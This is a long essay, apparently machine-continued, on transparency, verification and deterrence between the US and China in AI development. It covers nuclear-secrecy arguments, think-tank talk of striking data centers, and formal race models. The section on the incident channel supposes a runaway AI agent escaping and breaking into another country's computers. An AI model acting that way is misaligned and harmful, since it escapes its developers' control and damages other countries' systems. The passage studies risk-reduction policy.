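Technologies that are both hard to distinguish and highly integrated fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control. They assessed 24 weapon technologies, some in more than one period, which gave 29 cases. Five fell into the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. Only one of the five led to an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems.

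The superpowers' attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons show how this happens. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 all failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans replied that they would not use it as a weapon, but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might help distinguish weapons from peaceful spacecraft, but that the information they disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk."

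Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are about as hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Yet states accepted intrusive inspections under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the technology's low integration, which means that an inspector in a nuclear power plant learns very little about tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also recognized that inspections would show Moscow they were not secretly building a bomb, which would give it less reason to attack.

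In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They expect that checking compliance with limits on the most general AI models would require access to algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. They consider an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency "fundamentally flawed" for this purpose.

Their earlier data support this conclusion only indirectly. They left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, and they describe AI as one of these. They also apply that description to AI as a whole, but an agreement might cover only the largest data centers, which are few, expensive and conspicuous.

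Governments can also make military uses of a technology easier to distinguish from civilian ones. In the early 1960s, the superpowers launched nuclear missiles and space rockets from similar pads. By the 1970s, they had moved many of the missiles into remote underground silos to protect them, so outsiders could tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies could agree on standards for military AI, such as distinct hardware or separate networks. These standards would make compliance easier to check, but if the military hardware stood in separate buildings, attackers would also know which ones to hit.

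### Planning for strikes on data centers

American analysts already discuss in public what it would take to attack Chinese AI facilities. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security adviser to then-Vice President Joe Biden. The report recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends finding a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

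Press coverage focused on the most extreme option. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes a passage on sabotaging the leading state's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, with the comment that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." Stokes calls the final option, destroying facilities with missiles and bombs, the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. He also notes that conventional munitions would be enough to destroy data centers, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*.

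At an online event, Stokes said he wanted the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others to start working out what intelligence would justify such actions, according to a South China Morning Post report that the blog *Quick Luddite Notes* quotes in part.

This falls short of a plan to attack, and CNAS is a think tank whose recommendations are not government policy. Its report assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, without judging whether or when that will happen, and calls its method "informed speculation." CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and finds that AGI is the guiding aim in Silicon Valley but not in China's AI community. It also warns that AGI's arrival may be neither sudden nor observable, which would make it hard to know when to act. It urges Washington to open diplomatic channels with China on AI. In Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian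 news report, Stokes warns that bombing would cross a major threshold that the United States and China have not crossed before. In a separate article summarized in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), Stokes and his colleague Daniel Remler argue for talks between Trump and Xi on military AI.

To justify a strike, Washington would presumably want to know how close a Chinese project was to success, which sites it depended on and what an attack would achieve. A Chinese declaration of capabilities and locations would supply much of this information. Unless it convinced American officials that no Chinese project was close to success, the declaration would help make the case for a strike and show where the targets were.

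Chinese officials could reasonably take the discussion seriously despite its caveats. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism." It stressed CNAS's ties to the US government and suggested that such ideas could later enter official policy. It also reported that Stokes had acknowledged the danger of escalation. Anyone in Beijing who proposed opening a training site to foreign inspectors would have to respond to that commentary.

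### Why a promise may not be enough

The monitoring state, A, could promise to use what it learns only to check compliance. In the model, that promise is credible only if A will still want to keep it after the inspections. When openness raises A's prospects in a conflict to 6.0, A will break any deal that gives it less. B can foresee this, so it refuses to open up that far, and A remains uncertain whether B is arming. Coe and Vaynman call this a commitment problem and argue that uncertainty about arming leads to war only when A can't make such a promise credible, since B could otherwise end the uncertainty by allowing inspections.

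Offering A more would not solve the problem. In the example, B could offer A the full 6.0, leaving 4.0 for itself. But B can get 4.29 by shutting out the inspectors and arming, so it would then be the one to break the deal.

Leaders who make a sincere promise may also leave office. Mueller expects leadership changes in both Washington and Beijing, probably before AGI arrives, and notes that benign intentions can turn malignant. A later government would still have the inspection reports but might not feel bound by the promise.

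Mutual openness does not remove the danger, because either state can shut out the other's inspectors just before it attacks, while its own information about the other is still fresh. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to let both sides arm and both open up. The two sides can still make a deal as long as the trade-off between transparency and security is not too severe for either. An independent inspectorate might be a better safeguard than reciprocity if both sides trusted it.

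The model may also make it too easy for B to undo the effects of openness. Coe and Vaynman assume that as soon as B ends its transparency, its prospects in a conflict return to what they were before. This may be roughly true if B revealed a training schedule, but not if it revealed a building's location or the layout of its power supply. A data center's owner can expel inspectors in an afternoon, but if they have seen that the site depends on one vulnerable substation, moving the chips or arranging another grid connection could take years.

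## The Chinese argument that transparency favors the stronger side

A state that opens a site to a rival cannot take back what the rival learns. Chinese writers on nuclear weapons have long argued that such exposure hurts weak states more than strong ones. In Beijing Review, a state-run English-language magazine, a research fellow at the China Institute of International Studies, a think tank under the Chinese foreign ministry, argued that a strong state deters others by showing its forces, because they can see how much damage they would suffer in a war, while a weak state that does the same shows an enemy how little there is to destroy. The fellow concludes that nobody should hold both to the same standard of transparency, and that weaker countries will naturally be wary when powerful ones ask them to open up.

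### Openness about policy but not numbers

The fellow distinguishes openness about nuclear policy, which China values, from openness about how many weapons it has and where it deploys them. The main example of policy transparency is "no first use," China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy has used them first. China announced it immediately after its first nuclear test in 1964. The reasoning is that if a state will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, countries that don't attack it with them have nothing to fear from its arsenal, so the arsenal's size matters little.

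Li Bin, a Chinese specialist in nuclear policy, helps explain why this does not satisfy Americans. Li's *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons* (2015) summarizes a project on Chinese experts' views by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. American analysts usually judge a threat by both what an enemy could do and what it intends to do. A pledge covers only intentions, and no inspector can check it in advance. According to Li, the traditional Chinese view is that transparency about intentions matters more than transparency about capabilities, and that a small nuclear force needs more secrecy than a large one.

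A pledge can still provide some assurance. Niu (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons and China’s National Security*, argues that China has constrained itself by repeating the promise for decades and urging other nuclear powers to adopt it, because breaking it would now do China more harm. But Niu, a doctoral candidate at Tsinghua University in Beijing, accepts that foreign critics find the promise hard to believe and says that China should address their doubts.

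Chinese officials have defended the secrecy about numbers. In 2020 Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that China needed "a certain degree of ambiguity" for its nuclear strategy to work. Lo writes in *American hostility means China can’t come clean on its nuclear arsenal* that Fu gave two reasons: the United States was pursuing hostile policies toward China and had about 6,000 warheads. Fu said China would join arms limitation talks only if Washington committed to reducing its arsenal to a level similar to China's.

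The government repeated much of this in November 2025, in its first white paper on arms control in 20 years. *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) analyzes the Chinese text for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. In the white paper, Beijing insists that nuclear transparency must be voluntary and suited to each country's conditions, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most. It calls its force "lean and effective" and names areas it wants to improve, including early warning, rapid response and its missiles' ability to get past defenses. Rust finds these references to modernization vague. They also illustrate a weakness of policy transparency, because a foreign planner who reads that China wants faster responses may worry that its leaders would take little time before firing.

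### The empty fortress

The Beijing Review fellow illustrates the value of secrecy with a story from *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, a classic Chinese novel. Zhuge Liang, prime minister of the kingdom of Shu, has no soldiers to defend his fortress against a formidable enemy. He makes the enemy believe the fortress is full of traps and ambushes, and the enemy withdraws. For the fellow, the story shows how Chinese strategists manage transparency and opacity, and how a weak state can protect itself from a powerful one by making its strength hard to judge.

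The trick depends on what the enemy does when it is unsure. Zhuge Liang's opponent suspects a trap and retreats. Uncertainty can protect a small nuclear force in a similar way, since an attacker that overestimates the force will expect heavier retaliation. But if Zhuge Liang's opponent had come because it feared what the defenders were preparing inside the fortress, assuming the worst would have been a reason to storm it.

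### Culture or arsenal size

Chinese authors explain the secrecy differently, and their explanations lead to different predictions. The Beijing Review fellow relies heavily on tradition, citing the empty fortress, Sun Tzu on deception, the Taoist preference for restraint, and the old advice to keep a low profile, which Deng Xiaoping took up in the 1980s. The fellow thinks the influence of these ideas makes it unrealistic to expect China to fully accept Western standards of transparency.

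Fu, by contrast, blames American hostility and the gap between the American and Chinese arsenals, both of which could change. Wu Riqiang, a Tsinghua University professor whose work Rust describes, focuses on how secure China's arsenal is. China used to regard most measures for reducing nuclear risk as harmful because it believed they would make its ability to retaliate less secure. Wu argued in 2025 that China may be entering a "new era" in which it trusts its arsenal to survive and can safely take part in such measures.

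Niu goes further and recommends more disclosure now. He understands why a country with a relatively small arsenal is reluctant to reveal much, and agrees that some kinds of transparency do not improve security. But he thinks China could say more than it does without becoming less safe. It could state that its new missile silos do not mean a shift to launch on warning, the practice of firing as soon as sensors detect an incoming attack. It could also confirm that its short-range missiles carry no nuclear warheads, and publish a regular white paper on its nuclear forces.

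Niu may underestimate the risk of the first suggestion. If China promised not to launch on warning, an attacker would know that the missiles in the silos would still be there when its own warheads arrived. China would have to trust that enough of its weapons elsewhere would survive, so the argument again depends on how secure its force is.

It is also unclear whether China is becoming more open. In 2015 Li thought it was. The government was displaying weapons at parades and tolerating more leaks on social media, although it had no system for publishing nuclear information regularly. Ten years later Niu wrote that Chinese experts needed more and more approvals to attend meetings abroad, and that foreigners visiting Chinese institutions faced similar obstacles.

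### Whether concealment protects a small force

Much of the argument rests on the claim that small forces survive because enemies cannot find or count them all. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker knows where every missile is and has a 95% chance of destroying each one. Against 20 missiles, it has a 36% chance of destroying them all. Against 400, it should expect about 20 to survive, and its chance of destroying them all is roughly one in 800 million, so the owner of the larger force can publish every missile's location and still deter an attack.

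The owner of the smaller force benefits from keeping even the number of its missiles secret. Suppose the attacker has found 20 missiles but thinks there is an even chance that it has missed five more. Its chance of a clean strike falls by half, to 18%. If the owner then announced that it had exactly 20, the attacker would know it had found them all, even though the owner had not revealed any locations.

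China relied on this effect for years. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay by a Chinese technical expert, calls it "quantitative ambiguity." After China acquired long-range nuclear weapons in the 1980s, its arsenal was so small that China could hardly count on it surviving an attack, and hiding the number of weapons made an enemy less confident of destroying them all. As American detection improved, ambiguity was no longer enough, and China put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. The United States has since worked on tracking those too, with anti-submarine forces and plans for satellites that could follow the launchers.

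This history partly supports the claim. Secrecy about numbers protected China for a time but became less useful as American sensors improved. China then had to pay for weapons that were physically harder to find. A government that relies on concealment therefore needs to ask how long the concealment will last and what will replace it.

### Who benefits when a strong state asks for openness

Demands for transparency also serve the states that make them. The United States has spent two decades on ways to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch or intercept them in flight, which strategists call damage limitation. Detailed figures on China's arsenal would help American planners judge how many interceptors they need. Chinese officials can therefore point to an existing program that could use the information against them.

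In 1993, Niu recounts, the United States suspected the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying materials for chemical weapons to Iran and forced it to undergo a search, which cleared the ship. Niu still lists the incident, along with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, among those that made China feel insecure in the following years. Even an inspection that establishes the facts can leave the inspected state feeling bullied, especially if the stronger side never has to submit to one.

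A demand for transparency can serve the side that makes it and still be worth accepting. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal that includes monitoring can leave both sides better off. Beijing's concern is getting enough in exchange. China also makes demands of its own. According to Rust, it says that all nuclear powers should join disarmament talks only after Russia and the United States, which have the largest arsenals, have made "comprehensive, verifiable and irreversible" cuts. Verification would serve China because it would require Russia and the United States to show others what they had destroyed.

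Some disclosures pose little risk to the weaker side. In September 2024, China notified the United States and several other countries before testing an intercontinental missile. Niu calls this a positive start and notes that Washington recognized its value. The notice reduced the risk that someone would mistake the test for an attack, without helping anyone locate China's other missiles.

### Whether trust has to come first

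Chinese officials often want the relationship to improve before they discuss measures for handling a crisis. Rust reports that in the 2025 white paper, Beijing ranks preventing crises above managing them and condemns states that stir up confrontation and then call for nuclear risk reduction. Some Chinese experts Niu cites compare American proposals for crisis management to a seat belt that could make the United States feel safer and so behave more recklessly toward China.

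The two countries also use the term "strategic stability" differently. To most American specialists, it means that neither side has a reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. Li writes that many Chinese use it to mean political trust and respect between countries. When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, they agreed to prepare an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability," according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). An American reader might expect such a plan to deal with warheads and missile defenses, but on Li's account, a Chinese official could expect it to cover the whole relationship.

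However, China's own record does not fit "trust first" as a general rule. In the early 1990s China invited American nuclear scientists in and showed them its weapons laboratory and test site. The Brookings essay describes this as a deliberate effort to build trust, so disclosure came before trust. The United States had indicated that it would receive Chinese scientists at its Nevada test site but later refused. According to the essay, Chinese organizers have worried ever since that Washington would block reciprocal visits again.

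A second attempt was an exchange program that nuclear weapons laboratories in the two countries ran from 1995 to 1998, on subjects such as verification and the protection of nuclear materials. In 1999 a committee of the US Congress published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets. The exchange ended, and attempts to revive it failed because the American side would not agree that it had benefited both countries. Niu says that policy experts in both countries widely criticize the Cox Report as inflammatory and poorly supported, but that it still strains scientific contacts.

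Both episodes suggest that small disclosures can begin without much trust if the other side reciprocates. They also suggest why a government might refuse to disclose first again. If each government waits until it trusts the other, neither learns how the other would treat a modest disclosure. Niu tries to avoid this problem by starting with topics that both sides would accept. For example, explaining nuclear doctrine counts as crisis prevention, which China prefers to discuss, but it would also help Washington interpret Chinese behavior during a crisis.

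### What secrecy costs

When a government does not publish figures, its rivals rely on their own estimates. Niu describes a widespread belief in Washington that China wants to match the American arsenal by 2030 or 2035. Chinese experts told a private meeting in Shanghai in March 2024 that China's aim was to ensure that enough of its weapons would survive an attack. They doubted that China had enough nuclear material to reach the 1,000 warheads the Pentagon had projected for 2030. China has not published plans that would let others check the belief in Washington, so American planners work from the Pentagon's projection. A congressional commission has recommended deploying nuclear forces in Asia in response to the growth of China's arsenal.

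More openness would not have removed all the alarm, because China's arsenal is growing. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which Niu cites, estimated that China had 410 warheads in January 2023 and 500 a year later. An honest declaration would have confirmed the increase and might have persuaded some Americans that its purpose was defensive, but others would have treated the figures as proof of the threat.

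China also failed to keep one of the largest parts of the program secret. In the summer of 2021, researchers studying commercial satellite images found fields of new missile silos in China. Because China had not announced the sites, it gained none of the goodwill that an announcement might have brought, and foreign governments had to guess what the silos were for. Niu writes that the discovery is still causing shock abroad.

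The images showed an attacker where the silos were, but a photograph of a closed silo does not show whether there is a missile inside. If some are empty, an enemy that cannot tell which still has to aim at all of them, which uses up its weapons. The fields may therefore be a modern form of the empty-fortress bluff. Declaring which silos held missiles would help an attacker much more than declaring where the silos were.

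China should have less reason for secrecy as its forces grow. The Chinese experts at the Shanghai meeting described the current expansion as a way to secure the arsenal once and for all, after years in which the United States had countered each small improvement. If the expansion succeeds, the argument that a small force must hide will no longer apply. The evidence so far is mixed. China gave notice of its missile test in 2024, but in its white paper a year later it still held that transparency should be voluntary. According to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026), China, Russia and the United States pledged in Shenzhen to discuss reducing nuclear risks. This would fit Wu's prediction, although Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and the pledge does not commit the three countries to reveal anything.

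China could also reply that survival depends on more than the size of its arsenal. If the United States builds Golden Dome, the missile defense system the Trump administration has announced, a larger Chinese force might be no safer than the smaller one was. But if China had a force it considered secure and still refused to discuss numbers, the cultural explanation would look stronger, and so would the suspicion that secrecy had become a habit.

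### Extending the argument to AI

Li, Fu, Niu and the Beijing Review fellow make these arguments about nuclear weapons. Applying them to data centers, compute or tests of AI models is an inference, and some parts of the arguments apply better than others.

The point about totals also applies well to data centers. If a state declares that it has exactly three frontier data centers, a saboteur that has found three knows it can stop looking. A rival that fears a hidden project wants the same assurance, so the total is the part of the declaration that most reassures the rival and most helps an attacker. China would have another reason for caution if it depended on fewer sites than the United States, since each one it lost would matter more.

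Li's account also suggests that China might be unwilling to reveal how capable its models are, even if they are weak. Many people in China believe that falling behind in technology invites attack, a belief Li traces to the First Opium War. Chinese strategists apply this reasoning even to technologies that nobody has deployed yet. A test result showing that a Chinese model lags behind its American rivals might calm Washington, but Beijing could see it as a signal that now is a good time to pressure China.

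The argument that secrecy helps nuclear weapons survive an attack applies poorly to data centers. China could rely on submarines and mobile launchers instead of hiding how many weapons it has, but a data center cannot move. Secrecy might still hide what the chips are doing and which site matters most.

Concealment also affects missiles and AI projects differently. A hidden missile survives to retaliate, so uncertainty about hidden missiles raises C, the cost of attacking, in the formula introduced earlier. Hiding an AI project does not provide a means of retaliation. It may lower s, the attacker's chance of success, but it may also raise p, the rival's estimate of the probability that the project is dangerous. Under MAIM, the rival attacks because it fears what is inside, and Zhuge Liang's bluff would have failed against such a rival. A state that hides a harmless data center to look strong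 may therefore give its rival a reason to strike.

Chinese writers also argue that nuclear secrecy keeps the peace, because it preserves China's ability to retaliate and so discourages an American first strike. This argument is harder to make for AI under MAIM, which requires each state's projects to remain vulnerable to the others. Secrecy that put a Chinese or American project out of reach would weaken the regime that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose. A Chinese strategist could accept this and still reject transparency, arguing that the United States has more ways to attack and would gain more from mutual vulnerability.

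### What the US–China AI dialogue has produced

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported. Its purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The two governments agreed on an incident channel later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington.

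Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, made a more detailed Chinese proposal in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI talks in November cover?"). The two governments would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report. The commentary argues that without such reports nobody can build a record of cases or learn how the risks develop. It also calls for China to participate fully in AI governance discussions and for more countries to have a voice.

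This is stricter than the voluntary transparency that Beijing defends for nuclear weapons, because staying silent would have consequences. However, it is a commentary and does not bind the government. Like the incident channel, it would require disclosure only after something had gone wrong. In November, Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Depending on the details, this could bring the talks closer to the results of model tests, which reveal more about what a country can do.

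In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement he described goes beyond Xi's November 2024 consensus with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

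The new understanding resembles a no-first-use pledge. It states how a country intends to behave without revealing anything about its forces, the kind of transparency China has long preferred. It also has the same weakness, because a rival cannot tell from a promise whether software is choosing the targets. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on November 28 that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

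The two governments still had to settle much of the incident channel when the leaders met. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer at each end. The next round of the dialogue was due on November 27, according to United Daily News. On November 16, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese official who believes that demands for openness serve the stronger side would find support in both the chip restrictions and Bessent's statement.

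Communication between the United States and China may also be too slow. Niu writes that existing channels need more than 24 hours' notice to arrange a call, and that Beijing has been reluctant to answer during major incidents, such as the 2001 collision of two military aircraft near Hainan. The United States and Russia test their nuclear risk reduction link every two hours. An AI agent that broke into another country's computers could do a lot of damage in a day, while the victim wondered whether the attack was deliberate.

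Even reporting an accident would disclose some information. To convince Beijing that a runaway agent was not a weapon, Washington might have to explain which model was involved and how it escaped. China would face the same problem if one of its own models escaped. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

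## Why leaders and laggards value disclosure differently

Chinese writers on nuclear weapons hold that only a strong state can safely show its arsenal. This assumes that showing strength doesn't reduce it, which is only partly true of a lead in AI. The leading state may own more data centers than the laggard, but it also knows better ways to train models, and it loses that part of its lead once the laggard learns them.

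### Four effects of disclosure

Telling a rival about an AI project can deter an attack by showing strength, but it can also pass on know-how and show the rival which scarce assets to attack. It also tells both sides how far ahead or behind they are, which can change how recklessly they race.

| Effect | On the leader | On the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Showing strength | May discourage a challenge, but proof of a large lead may frighten the laggard into attacking | Has little strength to show, and may invite pressure by revealing weakness |
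| Exposing scarce assets | Costs little if the work is spread over many sites, and a great deal if one site does most of it | Usually costs more, because each site is a larger share of the total |
| Passing on know-how | Loses the most, because it has more methods worth copying | Has less to lose and more to learn |
| Changing the race | May take more care if it is far ahead, or cut corners if the laggard is close | May give up if it is far behind, or cut corners if it is close |

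An unfinished AI model can't retaliate as a nuclear arsenal can, so a laggard that sees evidence of the model's strength mainly learns that time is short. *Demonstrating Restraint* models a laggard that has to decide whether to attack before the leader gains a decisive advantage. The laggard doesn't know whether the leader would then violate its sovereignty, and impressive test results don't help it find out.

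Weak defenders are also harmed when strong ones can prove their strength. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), a paper mainly about other problems, shows this with a simple game. An attacker faces a defender that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker can't tell which, its best choice is a minor attack, with an expected payoff of 1.5, compared with 1 for no attack and 0.5 for a major one. The defender gets 2 whether it is strong or weak. The paper then adds an AI system that can prove the defender's strength. A strong defender now escapes attack and gets 3, but the attacker treats silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack on a weak one. On average, the defender does worse than it did without the system. Promising in advance to stay silent would help, but a strong defender would gain by breaking the promise.

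In the earlier example of the ten sites, a rival took silence as a sign of danger. A laggard that stays silent can suffer in two ways, since a frightened rival may suspect it has a hidden weapon and an ambitious one may think it is an easy target.

### What the loss of one site costs

A state with 20 equal sites loses 5% of its compute when an attacker destroys one, while a state with four loses 25%. An attacker has to destroy ten sites to halve the first state's compute, but only two to halve the second's.

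Suppose the leader has the 20 sites and the laggard has the four, so the leader has five times as much compute. If each destroys one of the other's sites, the leader has 19 left and the laggard three, a ratio of more than six to one. After three such exchanges, the ratio is 17 to one. Equal losses would therefore leave the laggard further behind, which gives it good reason to keep its locations secret. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, similarly expects states with relatively small nuclear forces to find it harder to combine monitoring with security.

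The result changes if the leader's sites are unequal. Suppose half of its frontier training happens at one of the 20 sites, and a rival cannot tell which. An attacker that picks a site at random disrupts 5% of the training on average. Once the leader names the site, the attacker can disrupt half. If the laggard divides its training equally among its four sites, a strike on any of them disrupts 25%, whether or not the laggard has disclosed what each one does. The leader therefore loses more than the laggard by disclosing how it uses its sites, even though it has five times as many.

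### Why the leader may have more to hide

The leader usually has more algorithmic secrets than the laggard, and the laggard could use them without building anything new. Spying probably saved the Soviet atomic bomb program a year or two, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). A laggard can have valuable secrets too, particularly if a shortage has forced it to use its chips more efficiently.

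A frightened laggard most wants to know the leader's schedule, because it shows how long sabotage would still matter. Suppose the leader will finish training a decisive model in six months. A laggard that needs three months to prepare an operation can spend the first three on talks. One that needs nine months knows it can't sabotage the training run in time, and has to consider stealing the weights or accepting the result. If neither laggard knows the date, each may act as soon as it can. The leader has less use for the laggard's schedule unless the laggard is about to catch up.

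A schedule would also help the laggard check whether the leader was keeping an agreement to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that have agreed to pace their research but can observe a rival's new capabilities only after a delay, once the rival deploys them. A longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead before anyone responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. A leader that discloses what it is training gives up some of this lead, so it may refuse to do so even if it doesn't fear sabotage.

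### How knowledge of a rival affects safety

Two formal models describe the race itself but leave out sabotage and theft. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins.

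The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose.

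With two teams, the formulas for safety, which can never exceed 1, are:

- If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses µ ÷ 2e.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses c ÷ (1 + e).
- If both capabilities are public, the stronger team chooses its lead over the other divided by e.

Putting some values into the report's formulas gives these chances of a disaster:

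| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When a team knows only its own capability, it takes big risks only if it is weak. The winner is therefore reckless only when both teams are weak, which is rare. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams may discover that they are nearly equal, and then the winner cuts corners however capable it is. As µ rises, this danger becomes more common than that of two weak teams.

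Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that the more teams know, the greater the risk, but in the fourth row of the table, where enmity is moderate and skill matters less, making both teams' capabilities public lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. Complete ignorance is always safest, but governments can hardly choose it. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that state because nobody knew how hard the problem was. A developer that trains one frontier model after another presumably has a much better idea of its own capabilities.

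Emery-Xu, Park and Trager keep most of this model but drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their version, a state's chance of winning depends on how far its score is ahead of its rival's:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × gap))

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. With a gap of 0.2, the leading state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20. A low m fits early research, where luck matters a lot, and a high m fits a well-understood technology, where a small advantage settles the outcome.

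In both models, enmity makes states less careful, and states are at least as safe when none knows any state's capabilities, even its own, as when each knows only its own. Making capabilities public is dangerous in both if enmity is high, a slight edge is decisive, and skill matters enough. As m grows without limit, the leader's choice of safety in the newer model approaches its choice in the older one.

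Leaders and laggards value disclosure differently when luck matters. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m, which measures how much small advantages count, is below 6, and more dangerous when m is above 6. When small advantages count for little, two states that discover they are close gain little by cutting corners, so both take more care. If each knows only its own capability, weak states keep taking risks because they expect to be behind.

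### What the models miss

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build more missiles instead of giving up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible information might have prevented this race. In the satellite race, information intensified competition instead. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States learned that it was slightly behind, sped up its own program, and launched a satellite four months later.

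South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without prompting rivals to follow. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify South Africa as a close competitor of the superpowers, but it is hard to see it as one. They also chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they are not a test of it. The satellite race is clearer evidence that governments hurried than that they took dangerous risks.

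The effect of a large gap also depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which uses another model of technology races, finds that a laggard will not use a risky technology before it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a 2021 model by Stafford and colleagues shows that a bigger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. Evidence that the laggard is far behind may therefore calm two commercial competitors, but not two governments that each regard defeat as a catastrophe.

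The basic versions of both models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser cause one too, they find that both states take less care. This version fits AI better, since a laggard can lose control of a model before catching up. But neither model lets a state choose what to disclose, so neither can show which disclosures a leader or a laggard would make.

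### When states show a capability

The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long have studied the choice to reveal or conceal secret military capabilities. They focus on those that work only because the enemy has a weakness it does not know about. A way into the enemy's computers, for example, may be worthless the day after the enemy learns of it, whereas a new tank is still useful.

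A state can't deter rivals with a capability it keeps secret, but proving that the capability exists may let them counter it. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could replace it and doubts that its rival can counter it.

| | The rival could counter it easily | The rival would struggle to counter it |
|---|---|---|
| The state has no substitute | Hide it | Uncertain |
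| The state has substitutes | Uncertain | Show it |

CANOPY WING, an American electronic warfare program, belongs in the first cell. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017), drawing on East German intelligence sources, describes it as a way to interfere with Soviet military command. The United States kept it secret because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited. But in 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying. This disclosure was less risky because the United States had other ways to listen, and changing the Soviet system would have been slow and expensive.

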